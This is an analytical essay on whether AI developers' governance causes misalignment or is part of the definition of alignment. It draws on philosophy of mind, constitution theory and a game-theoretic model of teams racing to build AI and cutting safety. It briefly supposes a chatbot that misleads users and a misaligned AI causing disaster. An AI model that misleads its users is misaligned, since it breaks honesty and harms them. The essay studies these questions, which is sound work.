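# Institutions and AI alignment: causes of misalignment or part of what alignment means

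## The two claims and how to tell them apart

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), alignment is a relation between an AI system and a standard that people want it to meet, such as the intentions of the company that built it or the values of the people who live with it. For example, if a developer wants its chatbot to answer honestly, a chatbot that does so is aligned with the developer in that respect, and one that misleads users is misaligned. Writers on alignment discuss the companies as well as the software, including what a company rewards its staff for, how long it tests a model before release, who inside it can stop a launch, and who is held responsible for any damage afterwards. Developer governance is a short name for these company matters.

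Two claims connect developer governance with alignment. The causal claim is that governance, together with competition between companies, affects how likely an AI system is to be misaligned. For example, a firm racing a rival may cut testing short and release a misaligned model that another month of work would have corrected. The constitutive claim is that governance is part of what it means for an AI system to be aligned, so a full description of an aligned system would have to mention the company that developed it.

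Smoking is a cause of lung disease and separate from it, so a doctor can find the disease on a scan without asking about cigarettes. Being unmarried is part of what a bachelor is, not a cause of being one. Someone who did not know a man's marital status could not say whether he was a bachelor, even if they knew everything about his body and character.

Philosophers draw a more general version of this contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) defines causal construction as causing a thing to exist or persist, or controlling the properties typical of its kind. In constitutive construction, people's concepts or social activity are necessary for the thing to count as a member of its kind. Watches normally exist because people have the idea of a watch, but an object with all the inner workings of a watch could in principle have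 always lain on a heath. A cocktail party could not exist that way because, on John Searle's account, which the entry uses, part of being a cocktail party is that people think of it as one. The dispute over alignment is about whether institutions only help cause a model to be aligned, as people's ideas cause watches to exist, or are part of what being aligned means, as people's ideas are part of what makes something a cocktail party.

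If only the causal claim is true, a thorough enough examination of a model would settle whether it is aligned, and the examiner could in principle ignore the company. If the constitutive claim is true, examining the model alone could never settle the question. The causal claim still matters in practice. Governments tax tobacco because smoking causes disease, without having to show that smoking is part of what disease means. In *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, Grietzer (2024) gives institutions a large causal role and reports the worry of Peter Eckersley, founder of the AI Objectives Institute, that markets favour powerful profit-maximizing systems that harm the public good. Yet Grietzer declines to add an "institutional alignment problem" to the technical one, partly because the phrase suggests that making institutions good means getting people to carry out a goal fixed in advance.

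Other writers use terms that blur the distinction between the two claims. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) applies the term "constitutive inputs" both to the user data that a company uses for further training and to system prompts, the standing instructions that a company attaches to a model. Training data is a cause of what the model becomes, while a system prompt may well be part of the product that the company ships. Because the paper uses one term for both, a reader could mistakenly think it had established the constitutive claim for company decisions in general.

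### What is aligned, and with what

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) start from the observation that alignment is a two-place relation. To say that x is aligned with y is to say that x and y agree in some way. Anyone who speaks of AI alignment therefore needs to specify both the bearer of alignment (x) and its target (y), the properties that the bearer must satisfy. Jha and colleagues point out that researchers often disagree about the bearer as well as the target.

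Under the standard narrow definition, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. Christiano now calls this intent alignment, and he restated it in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Better information would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

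This definition doesn't involve a company unless H happens to be one. Christiano called it extremely imprecise because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more problematic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that much research has moved away from motives for a similar reason. Scientists do not yet know what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so this research uses the plainer aim of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". That aim changes which facts about the model matter, but it still doesn't include facts about the company.

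An early objection to the narrow definition helps explain the appeal of the constitutive claim. In the discussion that followed Christiano's proposal, Wei Dai objected that the definition excluded problems he thought urgent, such as protecting people's values from manipulation, and so made them look less important. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities covertly. Similarly, someone who thinks company conduct is the most urgent problem in the field may want "alignment" to cover it, for fear that it will otherwise lose money and attention. That concern is a reason to care about governance, but it is a poor guide to what alignment is.

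### Five roles for an institution

A company or a regulator can be relevant to a judgment about alignment in five ways. It can help cause the model's behaviour, serve as evidence about that behaviour, set the target for alignment, be part of the system judged aligned or misaligned, or be a condition in the definition of alignment. Only the last two make the institution part of alignment itself, as the constitutive claim requires.

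The familiar claim is that institutions can cause misalignment. Hurried testing, badly chosen training rewards and an ignored warning from the safety team can each contribute to a model's misalignment.

Evidence for an outcome is often also a cause of it, but it doesn't have to be. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, a falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming but doesn't cause it, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. A company's habit of publishing unflattering test results might be similar. Publishing the results doesn't change the model, but a company that does so probably also trains its models with care.

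Of the roles an institution can play, setting the target is the one people most easily mistake for being part of what alignment means. Suppose a company builds a tutoring model that gives hints and withholds answers, because the founders want pupils to do the work. An investor then buys the company and wants the model to give answers, since that keeps pupils subscribed. Nobody changes the model, so it keeps giving hints, but it no longer does what its owner wants. Because the sale changed whether the model counts as aligned, ownership may look like part of alignment.

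The sale changed whose wishes count as the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives the example of Xanthippe, who became a widow the moment her husband Socrates died. The philosopher P. T. Geach called this a "mere Cambridge" change, in which a new description becomes true of someone although the real change took place in somebody else. The sale changed the tutoring model only in this sense. The model matched the founders' wishes before the sale and still does, and it clashed with the investor's wishes all along. Once the speaker says whose wishes are the target, the sale makes no further difference to whether the model is aligned.

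The same holds when different groups have different wishes at the same time. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a system well aligned with its shareholders' goals may be deeply misaligned with the interests of its stakeholders, and concludes that "alignment must be understood as a problem of governance". The example is sound, but by itself it shows only that the same model can be aligned with one target and misaligned with another. Governance is needed here because somebody has to choose between the targets.

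A defender of the constitutive claim could reply that there would be no target unless some institution chose one. That is often true, as it is of speed limits. A parliament has to set the limit before anyone can break it, but whether a car is speeding depends on its speed and the posted limit, not on how the vote went. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) separates the question of what sets up a social category from the question of what conditions something must meet to belong to it, and notes that philosophers dispute how sharp this distinction is. It is sharp enough to be useful for alignment, because two companies with different governance can set the same target. Someone might also insist that a target counts only if an accountable body chose it. Accountability would then be part of the definition of alignment, and the institution would do more than set the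 target.

An institution is part of the bearer of alignment when we assess something larger than the model. For example, a hospital may use software to suggest drug doses and have a pharmacist check them. If we ask whether the dosing service does what patients need, we are assessing the pharmacist as well as the software.

Adding a condition to the definition of alignment is different, because the bearer of alignment can still be the model alone. One could coherently say that a model is aligned only if it does what its target requires and outsiders can inspect and correct its developer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reliabilism cites an early example of a concept defined partly by a process, F. P. Ramsey's 1931 proposal that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and produced by a reliable process. If two people hold the same true belief about when a train leaves,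 with the same confidence, but one read the timetable and the other made a lucky guess, only the first has knowledge on Ramsey's account.

Alignment might be like knowledge in this respect, with a sound development process as part of what it is. But there is a well-known puzzle about why the process should matter once the result is good. Linda Zagzebski argued that if an espresso tastes good, it makes no difference that it came from an unreliable machine. She was arguing against the idea that a reliable source explains why knowledge is worth more than true belief, but her point also applies to alignment. Anyone who includes governance in the definition of alignment has to explain what it adds to a model that already meets its target, beyond reassurance that the next model will probably meet it too.

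### The same-model test

We can find out which claim an argument supports by holding the model and the target fixed, changing only the governance, and asking whether the verdict on alignment must change. Suppose firm A tests its models at length and has a board that can stop a release, while firm B has neither safeguard. Both firms nevertheless end up with identical model files, instructions and tools, and both want the same behaviour. Anyone who holds that A's copy is aligned and B's is not, simply because of how the firms are run, accepts the constitutive claim. The causal claim gives no reason to judge the copies differently. It implies that such a coincidence is unlikely, since B's methods usually produce a worse model.

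The test is similar to one that the philosopher David Lewis used for intrinsic properties, which are the properties a thing has purely because of how it is. Perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but can differ in their other properties if their surroundings differ. Alignment is a relation, so the test needs a version for pairs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one. A two-place relation is intrinsic if two things stand in it only because of how they are and how they are related to each other. Being made of the same metal is plausibly intrinsic, but having the same cousin is not, because it depends on a third person. On the constitutive claim, with the model as bearer, alignment is like having the same cousin because it also depends on a third party, the company.

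The test requires two precautions. First, the target has to stay the same throughout. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment should be assessed against intentions or other targets fixed beforehand, because "what the system was supposed to do" is easy to reconstruct once the results are in. If a speaker counts harm to the public as misalignment whatever the original target was, any governance failure that ends in harm will seem to have changed the verdict, even though the verdict changed only because the speaker changed the standard. Second, the comparison has to concern one model at one time. If Firm B retrains its copy next month and spoils it, there are then two different models to compare, and bad governance caused the difference between them.

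The test does not refute either view. A person who thinks governance is part of alignment can reasonably answer that the verdict must change. But the test shows how much that answer asserts, and therefore how much an argument for it must prove. No amount of evidence that careless firms produce worse models bears on this case, because the two copies are identical.

### Screening off

The same point has a form in probabilities. One fact screens off another when, once the first is known, the second tells us nothing more about the question. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C screens off A from E when

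P(E | A & C) = P(E | C),

where P(E | C) is the probability of E given C. The entry's illustration supposes that smoking causes lung cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. Smoking then raises the probability of cancer, but for someone who already knows how much tar is there, it makes no difference how the tar arrived.

Suppose firm A's process yields an aligned model 90% of the time and firm B's 60% (the numbers are invented). Someone who knows only which firm made a model should be 90% confident that it is aligned if firm A made it, and 60% if firm B did. Now suppose 95% of aligned models pass a certain test, as do 20% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models from firm A, 855 of the 900 aligned ones pass and 20 of the 100 misaligned ones do, so a model that passes is aligned with probability 855/875, or 97.7%. For firm B the probability is 570/650, or 87.7%. Passing a second test with the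 same error rates, and errors independent of the first test's, narrows the gap further.

| What the observer knows | Confidence, firm A | Confidence, firm B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm only | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| The firm and one passed test | 97.7% | 87.7% | 10 points |
| The firm and two passed tests | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2.4 points |

On the causal claim the gap closes completely once the observer knows all the facts about the model and the target:

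P(aligned | firm, model, target) = P(aligned | model, target).

The firm's name was useful only as a stand-in for facts about the model, so it adds nothing once we have all those facts. This holds whether the firm's governance helped cause the model's behaviour or was only evidence about it. In the barometer case, the reading is only evidence, and it too is redundant once we know the air pressure.

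If the constitutive claim is true, the equation can fail. Suppose alignment requires an accountable developer, and only firm A is accountable. Even if an observer knows everything about two identical models that both meet the target, whether each one is aligned can still depend on who made it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains why correlations of this kind are hard to remove. If E, F and G are unrelated events, the compound events "E and F" and "E and G" are correlated because both include E, and there may be no cause that screens one off from the other. "The firm is accountable" and "the model meets its target and the firm is accountable" overlap in the same way.

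The constitutive claim also changes what the numbers at the start of the example measure. If alignment requires accountability and firm B is unaccountable, then none of its models is aligned, and the 60% must be the rate at which they have some lesser property, such as behaving as intended. Defenders of the constitutive claim can accept this, but they then cannot cite such rates, which researchers obtain by examining models, as direct measurements of alignment in their sense.

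In practice nobody has all the facts about a model. Tests are imperfect, and researchers cannot yet determine a system's goals from its internal workings, so the gap in the table shrinks but doesn't close, and the firm's name remains informative. I suspect much of the confusion begins here, because the firm's name is always useful evidence about alignment and so can come to feel like part of what alignment means.

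### Where the test stops

Both the same-model test and the equation above assume that the model is the bearer. Someone who thinks the bearer includes the company will say that changing the governance changes the bearer, even if the model stays fixed. Removing the pharmacist from the hospital's dosing service changes the service although the software is the same, so it would be odd to demand the same verdict on the service before and after.

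Grietzer expects that influential AI systems will soon be composites of many AI and non-AI components, and attributes their real effects to how a model, its training, its interface and its users' habits work together. If people want to assess the composite, then parts of an institution may be part of the thing being assessed, and changing them changes that thing.

Treating the model and the company as a single composite system makes governance part of that system's alignment, but leaves open whether governance is part of the model's own alignment. Someone who says "this model is misaligned because its developer is badly run", and defends the claim by pointing to the composite, has shifted from a claim about the model to one about the composite. Drawing the boundary around the company also needs a justification. The model's dependence on the company is not enough, because a thing can depend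 heavily on its causes without containing them.

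## Causes and parts in the extended mind debate

Philosophers of mind have argued since the late 1990s about whether something a person's thinking depends on can be part of that person's mind. The argument began when Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, compared two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in the notebook and walks there too. It seems clear that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If they are right, part of his belief lies outside his body.

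Under Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it as thinking when it happens elsewhere. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit a gap. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers concluded that pressing the button can be part of the player's thinking.

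Clark and Chalmers also imagined Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street. On their view, the two men have different beliefs. This resembles the same-model test, with the notebook in place of the company, and here the verdict does change. But the argument relies on the fact that Twin Otto also walks to a different street. It covers external things that shape present behaviour, which they contrasted with facts about a person's distant past. A developer's testing policy during training belongs to the model's past. Two identical models give the same answers however differently their makers were run, so the reason for counting Otto's notebook does not apply to the testing policy.

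### The charge of a fallacy

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with the joke "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" They suggest Clark would answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. Two things are coupled when they interact closely, so that they change together. Adams and Aizawa say that moving from "X is causally coupled to a cognitive process" to "X is part of that process" commits the coupling-constitution fallacy. Nerves, for example, are coupled to the muscles they control but are not part of those muscles. Aizawa (2010), in *This makes no sense in physical theory?*, repeats another of their examples, a thermostat containing a metal strip that expands and contracts with the temperature of the room. The strip and the air conditioning affect each other through the room, but that is no reason to say the strip's expansion extends into the room.

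The charge does not show that Otto's notebook is outside his mind, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Adams and Aizawa therefore add a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They hold that thinking must involve some representations whose meaning doesn't come from convention. Unlike the word "dog", which means dog because English speakers use it that way, a thought about dogs doesn't need anyone to agree on its meaning. They add that brains process information differently from notebooks or DVD players, which is why a brain can recognize faces in varied conditions and a DVD player can't. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what cognition is, and offer theirs as the view that current evidence favours.

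A dispute about whether a company is part of an AI system's alignment needs the same kind of theory, and listing the ways the company affects the model won't provide one. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa (2012) argues that advocates of the extended mind still underestimate how common the simplest coupling arguments are, even though philosophers widely accept that these arguments fail.

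In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark attributes much of the dispute to critics misreading him. Menary (2010) explains in *The Extended Mind* that Clark was asking when an object such as a notebook becomes part of a larger system that thinks, and wasn't trying to show that the notebook itself thinks. A part need not share the properties of the whole. For example, we don't expect every subsystem that supports conscious thought to be conscious itself.

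Menary's own reply depends on whether the influence runs both ways. He agrees that a diary isn't part of someone's memory merely because it prompts them to remember an appointment. But he argues that when handling the notebook and the processes in the brain keep adjusting to each other, the two together make up a third thing, the process of remembering. He compares this to a neural network, where coupling the input layer to the hidden layer doesn't make it part of the hidden layer, but both are parts of the network.

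Menary's reasoning is a good answer to the example of nerves and muscles, which are both parts of a moving body although neither is part of the other. Applied to AI, however, it supports the constitutive claim less than its defenders may want. A company that continually monitors and adjusts a model might belong to a larger system that includes them both, but it still wouldn't be part of the model.

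Other philosophers doubt that the distinction between causes and parts is clear enough to support a charge of fallacy. As Menary reports, Susan Hurley complained that philosophers rely on it without explaining it, and Don Ross and James Ladyman argued that it plays no role in mature sciences such as physics and economics. They trace it to a picture of the world as a set of containers with smaller containers inside. Water doesn't fit that picture well, because its familiar properties come from its molecules constantly forming short-lived groups and breaking apart. Ross and Ladyman also deny that claims about what happens "inside" the thermostat's strip can be translated into the terms of physics. Aizawa answers that the strip expands when it gets warmer and the room does not, and that if their rules can't account for this, the rules may be wrong.

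If Ross and Ladyman are right, the constitutive claim about alignment also faces a problem. The claim is that governance is more than a cause, but without a distinction between causes and parts, it is hard to say what else governance could be.

The word "constitutes" is also ambiguous. Another post on Aizawa's blog, *The Ambiguity of “Constitution”* (2010), points out that "X constitutes a cognitive process" can mean that X is one part of the process or that X simply is the process, as in "that constitutes a good answer". Someone who says that governance constitutes alignment could likewise mean that governance is one part of alignment or that good governance is all there is to it. The second claim is much stronger, and few people would accept its implication that a well-governed model is aligned even if it ignores its instructions.

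### Finding parts by experiment

The philosopher of science Carl Craver proposed an experimental test for parts in his 2007 book on explanation in neuroscience. He called it mutual manipulability. Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, restate it as three conditions. What X does is part of what makes up the activity of a whole, S, if and only if:

1. X is a physical part of S, and its activity is part of S's activity.
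2. It is possible to intervene on X's activity and so change S's activity.
3. It is possible to intervene on S's activity and so change X's activity.

A car cruising along a road illustrates the test. If the driver eases off the accelerator, the engine slows and so does the car. If friction on the car increases, the car's motion changes and the engine works harder, so the engine passes the test. The ashtray is also inside the car, but it fails because changing it doesn't affect the cruise and changing the cruise doesn't affect it. Craver also used the test to rule out side effects. Blood flow in parts of the brain rises when people perform a mental task, but preventing the rise doesn't stop them from performing it, so he concluded that the rise is not part of how the brain performs the task.

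Craver required each intervention to be ideal, meaning that an intervention on the car's motion may affect the engine only through that motion. Baumgartner and Casini argue that this is impossible. Suppose an intervention changes both the car's motion and the engine's activity. Either the change in motion causes the change in the engine, or the intervention affects both by separate routes. The standard view is that causes and effects must be separate things, and the car's cruising includes the running of its engine, so the motion can't be the cause. The intervention must therefore affect both by separate routes, which makes it "fat-handed" rather than ideal. The argument applies to every whole and its parts, so nothing satisfies the third condition.

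Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, replied that the critics had failed to separate what it is to be a part from how scientists find parts. They now say that a part of a process is something that lies causally between its beginning and its end. Cycling, for example, begins with pedalling and ends with the bicycle moving. The spindle that joins the two pedal arms lies causally between the pedalling and the movement. If someone pedals while the spindle is jammed, the bicycle doesn't move as it should. If someone turns the spindle directly, the bicycle moves. When someone pedals normally, the spindle turns. Together, these results establish that the spindle is a part, as long as it turns in a similar way and by similar amounts in these experiments.

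A thing that fails these experiments may still be a part. For instance, removing one kidney may not affect the body's control of its fluids, because the other compensates. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that such a test can never show that something is not a part. Some writers on the extended mind have adopted the test as a neutral way to settle their dispute, but it could only support counting the notebook as part of the mind. Baumgartner and Casini also object that the test makes parthood a kind of causal relation, whereas Craver originally aimed to explain how parthood differs from causation.

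They also find the phrase "causally between" unclear. Craver and his co-authors count a bicycle's bottom bracket, the housing that holds the spindle in place, as part of the process. But pedalling has no effect on the bracket, which only makes it possible for the pedals to drive the wheels. If that is enough to put the bracket causally between pedalling and moving, then gravity and a moderate temperature are causally between them too. The obvious way to include the bracket and exclude gravity is to say that the bracket is part of the bicycle, but that would bring back the parthood condition, which the 2021 version dropped.

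Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, called No De-Coupling, turns the problem with Craver's test into a definition. Nobody can change what a whole does without changing what at least one of its parts does, and they take this unbreakable link to be the mark of constitution. More exactly, something is a constituent of an activity if it belongs to a set that meets four conditions:

- The members of the set are physically parts of the activity.
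- Every cause that changes the activity also changes at least one member of the set directly.
- The set contains nothing that could be left out without breaking this link.
- The link survives however many further causes of the activity we consider.

On this theory, both kidneys are constituents of fluid control, but the bottom bracket is not a constituent of cycling. No single experiment can show that the link is unbreakable, so researchers have to keep trying to break it. If they keep failing, constitution is the best explanation for the failures. Like Craver's theory, this one starts from parthood. Baumgartner and Casini say that writers in this field take for granted which things are parts of which.

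### Parts that take time

Many philosophers, including Craver in his 2007 book, distinguish causing something from being part of it. Ylikoski, in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, explains the usual reasons with the example of a fragile glass. An explanation of how the glass became fragile describes causes in its history, while an explanation of what makes it fragile now describes its molecules and the bonds between them. Causes take time to work, but the molecules make the glass fragile at every moment. The molecules could also exist without the glass, whereas the glass could not exist without any parts. Similarly, an explanation of how a chatbot became honest would partly describe the company, while an explanation of what makes it honest now would describe how the chatbot works.

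*Diachronic Constitution* ("diachronic" means extending over time) challenges this division. It argues that in some systems, constitution just is continuous two-way causation. One example is a crowd in a square that hears a loud noise and starts running. People's separate movements produce a common direction, which then affects where each person runs. Another is a fluid heated from below. Once the temperature difference is large enough, the molecules produce regular rolls of turning fluid, and the rolls limit how the molecules can move.

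If that is right, something can be both a cause and a part. But the argument starts from the assumption that the people are part of the crowd and the molecules are part of the fluid. It explains how the members of a system make it up over time, but gives no rule for deciding what the members are. A thermostat and a room also affect each other continuously, yet most people would say that the room is not part of the thermostat, even if both are parts of one heating system.

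### A developer and its model

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and employs a safety team that tests new versions and reads a sample of live conversations. If the company cuts the team, later versions behave worse. If the chatbot starts giving dangerous advice, the team changes its tests. Changing either the company or the chatbot's behaviour therefore changes the other, so the second and third of Craver's conditions seem to hold, leaving aside the trouble with ideal interventions.

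The experimental conditions in Craver's test seem to hold for the newspapers as well as for the safety team. A critical story can make the company change the chatbot, and a misbehaving chatbot produces more stories. Nobody thinks the newspapers are part of the chatbot, but Craver's test excludes them only because it requires parthood first, and the two sides disagree about whether the company is part of what we are assessing. The safety team is part of a service that includes the people who run it, but it isn't part of the model, and the newspapers are part of neither. The experiments give the same results whichever we are assessing. They become useful once someone has drawn the boundary, when they can show, for example, that the safety team affects the service and the company's canteen doesn't.

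In the 2021 version, the choice of where the process begins has the same effect, and the test provides no way to make that choice. If the process begins with a user's question and ends with the answer, the model lies between the two, as does any employee who has to approve the answer before it goes out, but the board that approved the chatbot's release last year does not. If the process begins with the decision to build a chatbot, the board also lies between the beginning and the end.

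Applying No De-Coupling to the model itself gives a clearer result. A thief who copied the model and retrained the copy would change how the copy behaves without changing the company's governance. The link between governance and the model's behaviour can therefore be broken, so governance is not a constituent of that behaviour, though it may well be a cause. The result differs if the whole is the service, assuming again that the employees who approve answers are inside it. Replacing them with stricter colleagues could change what users receive while the model stayed the same, so a list of the service's parts would be incomplete without them.

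The argument from continuous two-way causation applies poorly to a company that publishes a model and never changes it again, and better to one that keeps changing a live chatbot, as xAI did with Grok in 2025. It is reasonable to assess the second kind of company and its model as one system, though whether the model is aligned remains a separate question.

### When the definition mentions other people

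The constitutive claim can also be true without parthood. A tenant's landlord is not part of the tenant, but we can't explain what a tenant is without mentioning someone who owns the property. Ylikoski warns against confusing this sort of question with the one about parts. He says that what makes something a member of a kind is quite different from what makes it have a certain property, and he thinks Alexander Wendt, an early advocate of constitutive explanation in the social sciences, confused the two.

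In a 1995 essay, the philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguished causal from constitutive construction, the contrast that the watch and the cocktail party illustrated. In her version, something is constitutively constructed if we have to mention social factors to define it. Tenancy involves a landlord by definition, so experiments on tenants wouldn't reveal this. Someone could therefore accept that the developer is not part of the model and still hold that a model counts as aligned only if its developer is accountable.

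Philosophers have had a similar dispute about personal autonomy, the ability to govern one's own life. Those who call autonomy relational agree that it depends on other people, but they disagree about how. On causal accounts, parents, teachers and friends help people develop the ability to think for themselves, and oppression can damage it, but we can describe the ability itself without mentioning those relationships. On constitutive accounts, being autonomous consists partly in standing in the right relations to others. Marina Oshana, who defends such an account, holds that two people could be psychologically alike and yet differ in autonomy because of their social circumstances. On her view, a slave who is content with his life is not autonomous, however carefully he has reflected on it, because someone else has power over how he lives.

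Oshana's comparison has the same structure as the same-model test, and she concludes that the verdict must change. John Christman objects that accounts like hers build an ideal of good social relations into the meaning of autonomy. Such accounts would deny autonomy to someone who freely and thoughtfully chose a life of obedience, such as a member of a strict religious order. The disagreement depends largely on what the concept is for. Dismissing the obedient person's choice because of the life it led to seems wrong if we want to know whose choices deserve respect, but other people's power over a life matters a great deal if we want to know who controls it.

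Autonomy plausibly includes a social condition because it means governing oneself, and it is hard to see how a person does that if someone else can overrule them at any moment. Alignment means agreement with a target, and that definition includes nothing about who could interfere. A defender of the constitutive claim could borrow from Oshana and argue that a model is not aligned if it behaves well only because an unaccountable owner has not yet chosen to change it. But the danger in that case is what the model will do after the owner changes it, which the causal claim already covers.

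## A mathematical model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, gave the causal claim a mathematical form. They imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skipping safety precautions. The race can end in a disaster. They don't specify what kind, but a badly misaligned AI is the obvious case. The model has four main quantities:

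- The number of teams is n.
- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. The spread of capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. If the team wins the race, s is the probability that its AI works without a disaster.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e = 0, it doesn't care who succeeds. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

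Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level affects whether there is a disaster.

### How much safety the teams choose

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so we can look for a symmetric Nash equilibrium, which is a safety level such that, if every team chooses it, no team would gain by changing its own choice.

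At such a level, each team wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε, which changes the result only if it would otherwise have lost to the best rival by less than ε. The probability of that is about ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains se whenever the result changes in its favour. The expected benefit of cutting safety is therefore ε × se/μ.

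The cost comes from the races that the team would have won anyway. It wins those with probability 1/n, and each now has an extra probability ε of ending in disaster, so the expected cost is ε/n. At equilibrium the benefit equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

Each team would gain by cutting safety a little if all the teams were above this level, and by adding a little if they were all below it. Safety can't exceed 1, so every team chooses s = 1 when μ is at least ne. Armstrong and colleagues give this result. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

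With μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 in a two-team race and s = 0.25 in a four-team race, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5 in the two-team race, both teams choose s = 1 and there is no disaster.

Two teams that start at full safety, with μ = 1 and e = 1, each have an incentive to cut it. At the start, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one drops to s = 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54, while the other's falls to about 0.41. Both teams have this incentive until both reach s = 0.5, where each expects 0.25, half of what it expected at the start. With e = 0.5, each team expects 0.75 at full safety and only about 0.74 if it alone drops to s = 0.9, so neither gains by making that cut.

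### When more information raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level s = x/(ne − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to move fast enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake it by taking even greater risks. Its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so the race is more dangerous when the lead is small.

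Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Spread (μ) | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity and the spread of capability are both low, the teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. At maximum enmity, knowing everyone's capability is at least as dangerous as each team knowing only its own.

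### The cost of alignment and the will to pay it

EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines the term as the extra cost of making an AI aligned compared with making an unaligned one. LessWrong's *alignment tax* describes two extremes: no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned AI, and the maximum tax, where aligning a system makes it useless. Both entries credit Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with a tax between these extremes. Researchers can lower it by finding cheaper alignment methods, or developers can become more willing to pay it, which may mean persuading one company or helping several to act together.

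Adding one parameter to the race model shows how the two approaches are related. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by k units, where the original model has k = 1. Cutting safety by ε then raises the score by kε, and the same derivation gives s = μ/(kne). With two teams and μ = e = k = 1, halving either k or the enmity e raises s from 0.5 to 1.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks, and reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. The first is mostly a technical change and the second an institutional one, but in the model both work by changing how much safety a team chooses.

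### What later models change

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes enmity in the model as how a firm compares two bad outcomes, a disaster and another firm's victory. A firm can therefore have low enmity because it likes its rivals or because it greatly fears a disaster.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, models two states that could build AI far more capable than humans. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend largely on how bad they fear the catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. If it is bad enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. If it is much less bad, both may race. Between these extremes, both states may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other to keep to it, or the leader may pause while the weaker state tries to catch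 up.

The 2013 model already allows for the first of these results. If a safe win is worth 1, a loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, enmity on the earlier scale is e = W/(1 + C). With W = 1 and C = 1, enmity is 0.5, low enough for the two teams in the earlier example to choose full safety. Roussel and colleagues mainly add the choice between racing and pausing outright, which makes trust matter. They also argue from surveys, expert statements and government actions that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as costly. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing such systems until scientists agree it is safe.

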